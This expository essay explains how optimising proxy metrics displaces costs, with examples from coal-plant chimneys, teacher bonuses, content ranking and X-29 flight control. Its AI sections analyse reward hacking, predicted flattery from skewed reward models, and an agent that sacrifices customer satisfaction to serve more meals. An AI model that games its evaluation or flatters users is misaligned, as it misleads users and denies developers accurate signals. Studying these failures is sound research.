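# How Optimising a Proxy Metric Displaces Costs in Large Technical Systems

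## Proxies, Goodhart's law and displaced costs

People who run large technical systems seldom measure exactly what they want. They measure something close to it, called a proxy metric, and adjust the system to improve that number. Sometimes the number improves while a cost grows in a part of the system it does not cover.

American coal power plants in the 1970s are a simple example. Federal air standards limited the concentration of pollutants such as sulphur dioxide, and regulators judged compliance by monitoring local air at ground level. Power companies built taller chimneys. The number above 500 feet rose from 2 in 1970 to more than 180 by 1985, according to *Air Quality* (2011), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. A taller chimney lowers the readings around the plant without reducing the amount of gas released, and the faster winds higher up carry that gas into other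 states.

The air near the plant was a covered quantity, meaning that the proxy took it into account. The air downwind was an uncovered quantity, meaning that people cared about it but the local readings left it out. A displaced cost is a worsening of an uncovered quantity caused by the same changes that improved the proxy.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any stable pattern in economic data "will tend to collapse" once the authorities try to use it for control. Central banks had been targeting whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. In a later account, posted on a banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that the chosen measures were the ones whose link to income broke down worst,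 and he called the law a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, and tightens one from Keith Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996).

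Campbell's law originated separately, in the evaluation of social programmes. In a 1970s paper, reprinted as Campbell (2011), the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator, and the more its use will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell reasonably counted these as two laws, since an indicator can be corrupted while the process stays largely unchanged. Displaced costs fall under the second law, which concerns distortion of the process.

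### Four ways the link breaks

"Goodhart's law" now refers to several different failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of measurement error on selection. Suppose an engineer tests a thousand pumps once each and keeps those with the highest measured efficiency. Measured efficiency M is true efficiency G plus random error, so the chosen pumps scored well partly because they are efficient and partly by luck. If G and the error are independent and normally distributed, with variances τ² and σ², and the error averages zero, then a pump that measures x above the average has an expected true advantage of only x·τ²/(τ² + σ²). With equal variances, half of the measured advantage is expected to be luck. This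 happens with any inexact metric, but the chosen pumps are still better than average, and nothing has got worse.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, engineers can measure how wind speed near the ground varies with height. An engineer who used that pattern to choose ever higher turbine sites would eventually pass the top of the atmospheric boundary layer (the lowest layer of the air), above which the pattern changes.

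Causal Goodhart arises when an intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, a developer may use an accurate map of wind speeds to site windmills. Enough windmills in one area will alter the wind and make the map inaccurate, even if the developer misunderstood nothing beforehand.

Adversarial Goodhart involves somebody else, with different aims, who responds to the metric. Soviet industry supplies the standard illustration, which Campbell took from studies of Soviet factories. When planners judged a nail factory by the weight of its output, it did best to make its largest nails. When they counted nails, it did best to make its smallest. Either way the country got too many of one kind and too few of the others. (Campbell admitted that the evidence for both laws was mostly anecdotal.)

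These categories sort failures by how the link between proxy and goal breaks, and they often occur together. The chimneys fit at least two of them. Raising a stack is a causal failure because it changes the path from the furnace to the monitor, and an adversarial one because the companies that raised the stacks had aims of their own. Neither category describes the effect on the air in the next state.

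The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, makes the same point about schools. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of the measured outcome, science, art and physical education don't count towards it, and schools put less effort into them.

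The least certain part of Russell's claim is the word "often". *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, objects that the claim is not obviously true. It argues that the claim is likely to hold if the optimiser drives the covered variables to values that would never arise naturally, but might not if those variables need only reach plausible values. This seems right, so displacement needs evidence in each case. Whether it occurs depends largely on how much slack there is, meaning room to improve the proxy without worsening anything else, and on whether the covered and uncovered quantities compete for one limited supply of effort, as they do in economists' multitask model.

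### Three things that are not displacement

A proxy can stop being informative without making anything else worse. In Goodhart's own example, a measure of money stops predicting inflation. The central bank can no longer rely on the measure, but that does not by itself make any other quantity worse. AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can fail in the same way. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes how, when a benchmark's questions leak into a model's training data, the score rises but becomes a poorer predictor of how the model will perform on anything new. The leak need not make the model worse at any task.

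The line between useless and harmful optimisation can also be drawn mathematically. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses results on the correlation between proxy and goal among options that score above a very high cut-off on the proxy. As extreme errors in the proxy become more common relative to extreme values of the goal, this correlation first falls towards zero, so that further optimisation achieves nothing ("weak" Goodhart). It then turns negative, and further optimisation makes the goal worse ("strong" Goodhart). Even the strong form is not quite the same as displacement, because a displaced cost requires only that one quantity the proxy doesn't cover get worse, and the goal as a whole may still improve.

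Falsified reporting also differs from displacement, in which the reading is true, at least for the place and conditions in which somebody took it. The air around the power plants, for example, really was cleaner. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rates, the share of recorded crimes that they solved. Officers could raise the rate without improving policing by failing to record complaints, or by recording them only after solving them. Campbell also reports that a burglar whom the police caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, many of which, in the view of the sociologist who studied the practice, the burglar had not committed. This harmed justice without any real improvement in policing, so it was fraud with victims rather than a displaced cost.

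The hardest case to separate is a trade-off that somebody accepts knowingly. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) lists several from ordinary software work, including caching, which stores results for reuse and so cuts running time but uses more memory, and compression, which saves storage and network traffic but adds work for the processor. An engineer who checks that the memory is available before adding a cache has moved a cost on purpose, having considered the memory use that running time alone doesn't measure.

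A change is an accepted trade-off only if the people who chose it weighed the cost against the gain, and knowing about the cost is not enough. The power companies presumably understood that smoke from a taller chimney comes down somewhere, but the standard gave them no reason to count it. An accepted trade-off can also become a displaced cost later, if the cache outgrows the memory and nobody is watching any more.

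### The test

A case has to meet three conditions to count as displacement, whether the system is a refinery or a language model.

1. The proxy improved under optimisation pressure. Somebody was pushing the system to improve that number, and it did improve.
2. An uncovered quantity got worse against a stated comparison, such as the same system beforehand, a similar system without the change, or a calculation of what would otherwise have happened.
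3. The same change caused both the improvement and the worsening.

Many striking stories fail as evidence of displaced costs. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Microsoft measures its programmers' productivity, describes the first two months of compulsory remote work in early 2020. Pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) rose by more than 20% per developer, while 78% of developers reported feeling burned out. These figures are good evidence that a single metric can mislead. The extra output may also have exhausted developers, but the figures don't establish this. Without an earlier figure for comparison, the 78% doesn't show that burnout had increased. A pandemic had also just begun, which could have worn people out whatever happened to the pull requests.

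The evidence for displaced costs is stronger for tall chimneys, which plants built under pressure from air standards. Concentrations of pollutants near the plants fell after the tall stacks went up, according to *Tall Stacks*, an encyclopedia entry, and acid rain then emerged as a serious problem. To isolate the effect of height, one would compare each plant with the same plant burning the same coal under a short stack. The mechanism is well understood, since sulphur and nitrogen oxides that stay in the air longer have more time to turn into acids, ozone and fine particles. The experts whom GAO consulted agreed that tall stacks generally spread pollution further, but they had difficulty saying how much of the pollution crossing state lines was due to height, because total emissions, the weather, and the temperature and speed of the gas also matter. One atmospheric scientist noted that smoke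 from a short stack can end up higher than smoke from a tall one. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, but its size is unknown.

The test does not show whether the displaced cost exceeds the gain. People living beside the plants did benefit from cleaner air. The gain and the displaced cost need not be equal, though there is a tradition in software of assuming they are. The interface designer Larry Tesler held that every application has some complexity that nobody can remove, and that the only question is whether the user, the application's developer or the maker of the platform has to deal with it.

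Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, tested a version of that idea. An AI agent made the same sixty changes to a web service in two software architectures and under five sets of working conditions, with ten runs of each combination. The total complexity of the finished code varied by only 7% to 20%, depending on the measure. But when the agent's instructions or automatic checks changed, the arrangement of that complexity shifted between 2.7 and 10 times as far in one architecture as in the other, across eleven measures. This is a fair demonstration that an amount can stay nearly constant while its location changes, though the study covers one small service and a fixed list of tasks, and Sagenschneider works on one of the two architectures.

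No such law applies to smoke. A wet scrubber, which sprays the exhaust gas with a material such as limestone, can remove 80% to 99% of the sulphur dioxide. Scrubbers and the other pollution controls use energy and are expensive, at roughly $107 million to $165 million for a full set at a typical 500-megawatt plant, according to figures quoted by GAO. But those costs appear in the plant's own accounts, where its owners can weigh them. Congress moved in that direction in 1977 by stopping states from giving credit for stack height beyond what a plant needs to keep nearby buildings from dragging its smoke to the ground. Companies could still build taller stacks, but one that needed 600 feet and built 800 gained nothing towards its emissions limit from the last 200.

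Microsoft applies a stricter rule to its own metrics, which it groups under speed, ease and quality. Houck and colleagues count a gain in one only if the other two hold steady or improve. The rule helps catch costs that move among those three. It also does not count any trade-off between them as an improvement, however good, which is more than the test for displacement requires.

### Where a cost can go

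A displaced cost can end up in at least six places, and one cost can reach several of them.

- Another physical quantity. A program runs faster and takes up more memory.
- Other operating conditions. A machine that engineers have tuned to pass its acceptance test may do worse in heat, cold or heavy traffic that the test left out.
- A later time. A quick software fix can meet today's need and leave extra work for whoever next changes the code, which programmers call technical debt.
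- Rare events. A thinner safety margin saves money every day and costs nothing until the unusual day when the system needs it.
- Other people. The smoke comes down on a town that has no say over the chimney.
- A minority of cases. Campbell describes an employment office that rated its staff by the number of people they placed in jobs. The staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help, a practice known as "creaming".

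Where a displaced cost falls strongly affects whether anyone notices it. Monitoring can show extra memory use within hours. An average can hide harm to a minority until someone splits the figures. A higher risk of rare failures is even harder to notice, because a system may run for years on a reduced safety margin without failing, just as it would have with the original margin.

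## Formal models of when a cost is displaced

Several formal models specify when improving a proxy must make something else worse. The oldest comes from economists studying how to pay people who have more than one task.

### Paying for one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills being tested.

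In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The school values both but can measure only basic skills, with some error. It pays a salary plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured achievement. The teacher will teach some of both for the salary alone.

The effect of the bonus depends on C₁₂, the amount by which extra effort on basic skills raises the cost of extra effort on thinking skills. The bonus displaces a cost only if C₁₂ is positive, because effort on one task then makes the other harder, and a bigger bonus increases effort on basic skills (t₁) but reduces effort on thinking skills (t₂). If C₁₂ is negative, each task makes the other easier, and a bigger bonus increases both t₁ and t₂.

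A school that understands this should set the bonus at

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of slightly more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which extra effort on each task becomes more costly as the teacher does more of it, r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The denominator lowers the bonus because noisy measurement makes pay risky, which is the traditional reason for small bonuses. The subtraction in the numerator is the effect of the second task. Suppose the tests are perfectly accurate, so that the denominator is 1, both tasks are worth 1 at the margin, and C₁₂ is half of C₂₂. The best bonus is then 0.5, half of what the extra basic teaching is worth to the school.

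The best bonus can even be zero, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home renovation. The client can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job that lacks any of these is worth nothing. They assume that the builder cares only about the total hours worked, not how those hours are divided among tasks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then draws all of the builder's effort to punctuality. For a flat fee, the builder will work up to some limit and divide the time as the client asks. The flat fee is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Few real tasks are as perfectly interchangeable as this result requires, but the case for weaker bonuses applies whenever tasks compete for the worker's effort.

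Employers can also keep tasks from competing for the same worker's attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom find it best to give one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. For example, a factory can more safely pay machine operators by output if someone else maintains the machines.

### Attributes under a resource limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a more general model, in which the shared resource need not be a worker's attention. The model was meant for AI systems but would apply equally well to a factory.

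1. A state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each.
2. A constraint limits which states are possible. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource.
3. Each attribute has a floor, below which it cannot fall.
4. Utility, the true value of a state, rises with every attribute. The proxy rises with some attributes and ignores the others.
5. An optimiser moves through possible states until the proxy reaches, or approaches, its highest possible value. It may take any route.

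By Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every uncovered attribute is at its floor. If an uncovered attribute were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resource on a covered attribute. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy would not have been at its maximum.

Their example is a website that ranks content for its users. The attributes are advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D, and the proxy is A + B. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero and that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement.

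| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Diversity and well-being fall from the first step, so there is a displaced cost throughout, but utility rises until the site reaches (5, 5, 5, 5). Whether a trade raises utility depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call an attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained by spending slightly more of the resource on it, which in this example is 1 divided by twice the attribute's value. At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so giving up some diversity for revenue raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5), every attribute has a sensitivity of 0.1, and any further trade lowers utility. The last trades are the worst, with the proxy gaining 0.14 and utility falling by almost 1.9 between (7, 7, 1, 1) and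 the end.

### How far utility can fall

Utility stops falling at 14.1 only because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero. Theorem 2 covers lower floors, and it depends on a condition called compactness. Roughly, this means that for any level of utility, however low, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either requires more than the available resources or has utility below that level, ignoring the floors. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually reduce utility to any given level, provided that the floor under an uncovered attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy for which this is not true.

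A two-attribute example from the philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, makes this concrete. Utility is x + y, the proxy is x, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ may be at most 20. In the best state both attributes are about 3.32, and utility is 6.64. If y has a floor of zero, maximising x ends with a utility of 4.25. If the floor is −10, it ends at about −5.7, because x cannot rise above 4.33 however far y falls. (The website does not behave like this. Squares grow again below zero, so pushing diversity down to −1 would use up resource instead of freeing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply Theorem 2 to the website, but strictly it illustrates only Theorem 1.)

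Compactness fails if people can keep making beneficial trades without limit. Suppose that x + y may be at most 5, x has no lower limit, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility as the unit of x did, so increasing the proxy in this way also increases utility.

Neth doubts that Theorem 2 captures when proxies fail, for two reasons that both seem right. First, floors in real systems may not be low. In Neth's example with a floor of zero, the state (2, 2) has a utility of 4, so a system that starts there ends up better off even after it completely optimises the proxy. Second, compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

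Neth offers a simpler condition. If some uncovered attribute is above its floor today, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's, then maximising the proxy must leave the system worse off. This condition is easier to check in a real system, but proxies can fail even when it isn't met. The website at (1, 1, 7, 7) doesn't meet it, because a site with no diversity and 5.77 of everything else would have a utility of 17.3, which is more than the current 16. Maximising the proxy still lowers the website's utility to 14.1.

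People can also set a floor themselves, for instance by giving a counter-metric a minimum acceptable value. If the website must keep diversity and well-being at 3 or more, maximising the proxy ends at about (6.4, 6.4, 3, 3). Utility there is 18.8, which is higher than at the start. Diversity and well-being have still fallen, but not disastrously.

### Covering everything with the wrong weights

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. Maximising such a proxy leads to a Pareto-optimal state, in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse. Some Pareto-optimal states are very bad. Cross and colleagues proved that, if the attributes can vary only within limits,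 maximising such a proxy can reduce utility to a given level exactly when some Pareto-optimal state is that bad.

In the website example, the point (10, 0, 0, 0) is Pareto-optimal and has a utility of 10. A proxy that weights revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the other attributes leads to a point close to this one, with a utility of about 10.3. Ignoring two attributes altogether gives a higher utility of 14.1.

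Cross and colleagues describe an AI agent that runs a restaurant and has accurate figures for both meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent might still sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. This is a weighting mistake and not, strictly, a displaced cost, because the proxy covers satisfaction. The restaurant's managers would see satisfaction falling. The theorem establishes only that such proxies exist, and Cross and colleagues do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

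### What the remedies assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simplest remedy is to hold every uncovered attribute at its starting value. If the proxy values the covered attributes correctly, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility. The remedy assumes that the optimiser can avoid changing many attributes that nobody has specified, which they admit is difficult. It can also block trade-offs that would raise utility. On the website, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units of resource, so revenue and engagement can't improve and utility stays at 16, although 20 is possible.

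Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy. People choose the attributes with the highest sensitivities, let the optimiser run briefly, and then choose again. On the website, they would start with revenue and engagement and stop with all four attributes at 5. Improvement is guaranteed if the optimiser lowers an attribute outside the proxy only when this helps the proxy, works slowly compared with the people supervising it, and lets them change its objective. If it might destroy resources for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe policy in the model is to switch it off at once.

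Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if each attribute brings diminishing returns. At each step, the proxy covers only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and everything else stays fixed. The website could trade diversity for revenue until both reach 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement. But people would have to measure every attribute and know how much each one currently matters. As Neth objects, anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

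Neth's more modest suggestion is to stop optimising when things are getting worse and look for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether utility is rising or falling, but even that may be too hard to tell if the cost appears years later or in another town.

### AI agents and the distortion index

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning to AI models. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting gaps in an evaluation instead of doing what the developers wanted. In the paper's model, an AI divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which evaluators measure. Each dimension has a true weight w, but the AI gives a measured dimension the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the dimension's weight in the evaluation and λ is the extent to which the evaluation drives the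 AI's behaviour. It gives an unmeasured dimension only (1 − λ)w.

The distortion index is the weight the AI acts on divided by the true weight. It is lowest, at 1 − λ, for unmeasured dimensions. Wang and Huang prove that these dimensions never receive more effort than they should and usually receive less. They also propose calculating the index before release, since developers can inspect the reward model, the program that scores an AI's answers during training. For example, if the reward model rewards pleasing answers too heavily compared with accurate ones, the index predicts flattery.

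The proof about unmeasured dimensions is sound, but it does not establish that costs are displaced, because it compares the AI's effort with the ideal division of the same budget rather than with the AI's earlier effort. In an example with w = r = 1 and λ = 0.5, two dimensions are equally valuable but only one is measured, and quality grows with the square root of effort. With a budget of 10, the unmeasured dimension receives 2 units of effort, while the ideal is 5. If further training triples the budget, it receives 6 and the ideal rises to 15. Quality on the unmeasured dimension has improved, even though its effort is still 40% of the ideal.

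The index is also less reliable than Wang and Huang suggest. They use it to rank dimensions by how much effort each receives, which works only if the true weights are equal. For example, an unmeasured dimension with a true weight of 4 and an index of 0.5 attracts more effort than a measured one with a weight of 1 and an index of 1. A dimension with an index above 1 can also receive too little effort, contrary to their claim. If three equally valuable dimensions have square-root production and indices of 1.1, 3 and 0.5, the first gets 12% of the effort when it should get a third.

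In their model, each tool an AI agent uses, such as a web browser or code editor, adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. Evaluators who could check five dimensions for each tool would cover 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. Their claim that coverage shrinks as tools are added holds as long as spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

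Wang and Huang's conclusion that reward hacking must become more and more severe doesn't follow, because it relies on distortion rising whenever coverage falls, which they have not proved. In the limiting case of no evaluation, every weight in their model is (1 − λ)w, so the weights are in the right proportions and the AI would divide its effort ideally. The claim may still be true of real agents. Wang and Huang suggest testing it by giving the same model larger sets of tools and tracking the kinds of quality that nobody scores, but they report no such experiment.

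### The slack objection

Wang and Huang's AI always uses its whole budget, so more effort on one dimension means less on another. But many real systems have slack. In *Constructing Goodhart*, the AI researcher John Wentworth considers a system with randomly chosen settings. A change that improves the proxy is then about as likely to help other quantities as to harm them. For example, if the Soviet nail factory whose planners counted nails happens to have absurdly large moulds, smaller ones will produce more nails, and those nails will be more useful.

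Slack makes a great difference on the website. Suppose that it starts at (1, 1, 1, 1), using only 4 of its 100 units of resource. The optimiser can raise revenue and engagement to 7 without touching diversity or well-being. The proxy climbs from 2 to 14, almost its maximum, and utility quadruples with no displaced cost. Theorem 1 still applies, but only the last 0.14 of the proxy requires a sacrifice. (An optimiser might do unnecessary damage along the way, since the proxy gives it no reason to be careful.)

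Wentworth answers that real systems seldom start with so much slack. When a change improves one indicator without harming another, everybody agrees to it and managers quickly adopt it. The remaining changes are contentious because they involve trade-offs. Most systems should therefore be near a Pareto-optimal state, where any further gain in the proxy harms something else. Such a gain can still be worthwhile, for instance if a factory run by perfectionists makes too few nails. In a comment under the essay, Wentworth adds that a proxy needs some slack to look good in the first place. While the proxy can improve without harming anything else, it rises and falls with the goal, and people learn to trust it.

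This is plausible for quantities that somebody watches. Wentworth's examples are the number, size and strength of nails, all of which a factory manager can see. It is less convincing for uncovered quantities, because people can't agree to an improvement nobody has noticed, even one that makes nothing else worse. New technology can also create slack where there was none. How much slack a system had left therefore has to be established case by case.

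The same proxy can also be safe for one decision and harmful for another. In Wentworth's example, the number of machines affects the value of the factory's output only through the number of nails, so counting nails is a good way to decide how many machines to buy. It is a bad way to choose the shape of the mould, which affects the size of the nails as well as their number.

### When the proxy is the goal plus noise

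Another family of models leaves out resources. As with the pumps, the proxy is the goal plus an error, and optimising means keeping only the options whose proxy score is above a rising cut-off. Whether this helps depends on how common extreme errors are (the error's tails).

Normally distributed errors have light tails, so extreme errors are rare enough that an outstanding score still indicates a good option. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is independent of the goal and its tail is light enough, the expected goal keeps growing as the cut-off rises, without limit if the goal is unbounded. When the tails are heavy, extreme errors are much more common, and an outstanding score is likely to reflect a very large error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the expected goal returns to the average of all the options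 as the cut-off rises, which is no better than choosing at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that the expected value of the goal can rise before it falls back when the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. Their analysis suggests that with heavy-tailed errors, even a proxy that has a 0.99 correlation with the goal may be unsafe for choosing less than about the top 14% of options.

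If the error is independent of the goal, selection cannot do worse on average than a random choice, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of passing the cut-off. Optimisation can leave people worse off than no optimisation only if the error depends on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examined two such cases in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. When the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more, the expected goal still grows without limit as the cut-off rises. In their heavy-tailed case, large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and the expected goal falls from 1 towards 0, its lowest possible value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the expected goal falls without limit.

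A shared resource creates this kind of dependence between the error and the goal. The website's proxy is A + B and its goal is A + B + C + D, so the error is −(C + D). Once the resource has run out, raising the proxy lowers diversity (C) and well-being (D), which increases the error. A shared resource is therefore one possible source of the link between error and goal that the noise models show can be ruinous.

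In practice, people rarely know the tails in advance. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the point at which optimising a general-purpose AI becomes harmful, because nobody can write down the true goal. A high correlation between proxy and goal offers limited reassurance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. Yet the version that scored highest on the proxy scored 986 for true satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang rightly caution that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems.

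### Conditions that cases can test

The models suggest that displaced costs should be common and large under four conditions. The most important is a shared resource, because without one or some similar link, the models give no reason to expect displacement.

1. There is a shared resource. It should be possible to name what the covered and uncovered quantities both draw on, and to show that the change moved some of it from one to the other. The tall chimneys fit loosely, since a fixed amount of gas had to come down somewhere. If the two quantities help each other, like complementary kinds of teaching, they should improve together.
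2. There is little slack. Costs should appear early in a system that people have already tuned carefully, and late or never in a neglected one. If a similar system did better on both quantities at the same time and for the same money, there was slack, and the trade-off was avoidable.
3. Optimisation pressure is strong. Each further gain in the proxy should cost more than the one before. At (1, 1, 7, 7) an extra unit of revenue costs the website about a seventh of a unit of diversity, and at (7, 7, 1, 1) the rate is about seven units. A cost that arrives in full with the first small improvement would count against the resource models.
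4. Nothing puts a floor under the uncovered quantity. A law, a physical limit or a counter-metric with an enforced minimum should not prevent displacement, but it should stop the loss at a definite point. The worst damage should occur where the uncovered quantity could keep falling without anybody having to act.

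## Aircraft control: performance bought with robustness

Designers of automatic controls can sometimes calculate a displaced cost before building anything. A theorem that the American engineer Hendrik Bode published in 1945 implies that, under fairly general conditions, making a control system better at resisting slow disturbances makes it worse at resisting some faster ones. The best-known example is the X-29, an experimental American jet of the 1980s that was almost too unstable to control.

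### Feedback and stability margins

A feedback controller measures what a system is doing, compares it with what the system should be doing, and acts to reduce the difference. If a gust lifts an aircraft's nose, for example, sensors detect the movement and the flight computer moves the control surfaces to bring it back down.

The computer and the hydraulic actuators that move the control surfaces take time to respond, so the correction always arrives slightly late. This delay hardly matters when the disturbance is slow, but the correction for a fast disturbance may arrive half a cycle late and push the nose further in the direction it is already going.

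The sensitivity function, |S(ω)|, measures this effect. For a disturbance that oscillates at ω radians per second (one cycle per second is about 6.3 rad/s), it is the size of the error with feedback divided by the size without it. A value of 0.1 means feedback removes 90% of the error, and a value of 2 means feedback doubles it.

The function's highest value, the peak sensitivity M, shows how close the system is to instability, in which errors grow until the aircraft is out of control. Engineers usually express that distance as two margins. The gain margin is how much stronger or weaker than designed the loop's response can be before the system becomes unstable. The phase margin is how much extra lag the system can tolerate, in degrees of a cycle. Flight control typically requires a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of about two in either direction, and a phase margin of 45 degrees.

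Aircraft need stability margins because no real aircraft exactly matches its designers' model. Engineers call a system robust if it tolerates this mismatch. A peak sensitivity of M guarantees a phase margin of at least 2·arcsin(1/(2M)), so guaranteeing 45 degrees requires an M of about 1.31 or less.

### Bode's integral

The theorem applies to a linear system, in which doubling the input doubles the response. It also requires the loop's response to fall at least as fast as the square of the frequency when the frequency is high. If the system is stable with the controller running, then

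∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = π·p.

Here p is the rate at which an error would grow without the controller. It is zero for an aircraft that is stable on its own. Bode covered only stable systems, and later researchers added unstable ones. If p is 6 rad/s, an uncorrected error doubles about every 0.12 seconds.

The logarithm of the sensitivity is negative at frequencies where feedback reduces errors and positive where it amplifies them. For a stable aircraft, the negative and positive areas under the logarithm's curve must cancel. If a designer halves the sensitivity between 0 and 10 rad/s, this contributes an area of −6.9. The designer must then accept +6.9 elsewhere, for example by doubling the sensitivity over the next 10 rad/s or raising it to 1.26 over the next 30. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place makes it rise in another. For an unstable aircraft,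 the positive area must exceed the negative area by πp, whichever controller is used.

Honeywell supplied the X-29's control hardware and software. Gunter Stein, a control engineer who worked for the company, gave a lecture on the integral in 1989, titled *Respect the Unstable*. In the printed version, Stein (2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it.

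Stein argues that a designer cannot make the dirt harmless by spreading it thinly over an unlimited range of high frequencies, because the hardware would have to respond very precisely at all of them. Real structures bend, and sensors and actuators lag, so above some frequency engineers can rely only on the response dying away. Stein calls this limit the available bandwidth. It is the shared resource in this case, since good performance and robustness both draw on it.

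### Stein's estimate for the X-29

Grumman built two X-29s, with forward-swept wings, to demonstrate new materials and aerodynamic ideas. The designers made the aircraft unstable on purpose. An aircraft is unstable in pitch if its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity, because raising the nose increases the lift, which raises the nose further. A stable aircraft avoids this but needs a tail that pushes downwards, which adds weight and cancels some of the wings' lift.

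The designers wanted only slight instability, at around the speed of sound and above. But at lower speeds lift acts further forward on the aircraft, and p reached 6 rad/s. Stein compares flying the X-29 by hand to balancing a stick one foot long.

To find the lowest possible peak sensitivity, Stein assumed an idealised curve. Sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the highest frequency at which the aircraft must perform well. It then stays at its peak M up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and equals 1 beyond that. The areas are:

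- Ω₁(ln M − 1) between 0 and Ω₁
- (Ωₐ − Ω₁)·ln M between Ω₁ and Ωₐ
- zero above Ωₐ.

Setting their sum equal to πp gives

M = exp((πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ).

For the X-29, Stein used p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 rad/s. The first row below shows the result for these values, and each of the other rows changes one of them.

| p | Ω₁ | Ωₐ | Peak sensitivity | Guaranteed phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 40 | 1.73 | 34° |
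| 6 | 0 | 40 | 1.60 | 36° |
| 0 | 3 | 40 | 1.08 | 55° |
| 6 | 3 | 80 | 1.31 | 45° |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 2.98 | 19° |

Most of the X-29's lost robustness came from its unstable airframe, which was chosen for aerodynamic efficiency, and only a little came from the demand for precise control. Giving up good control at low frequencies altogether would have raised the guaranteed phase margin by only about 2 degrees, while a stable airframe would have raised it by 21.

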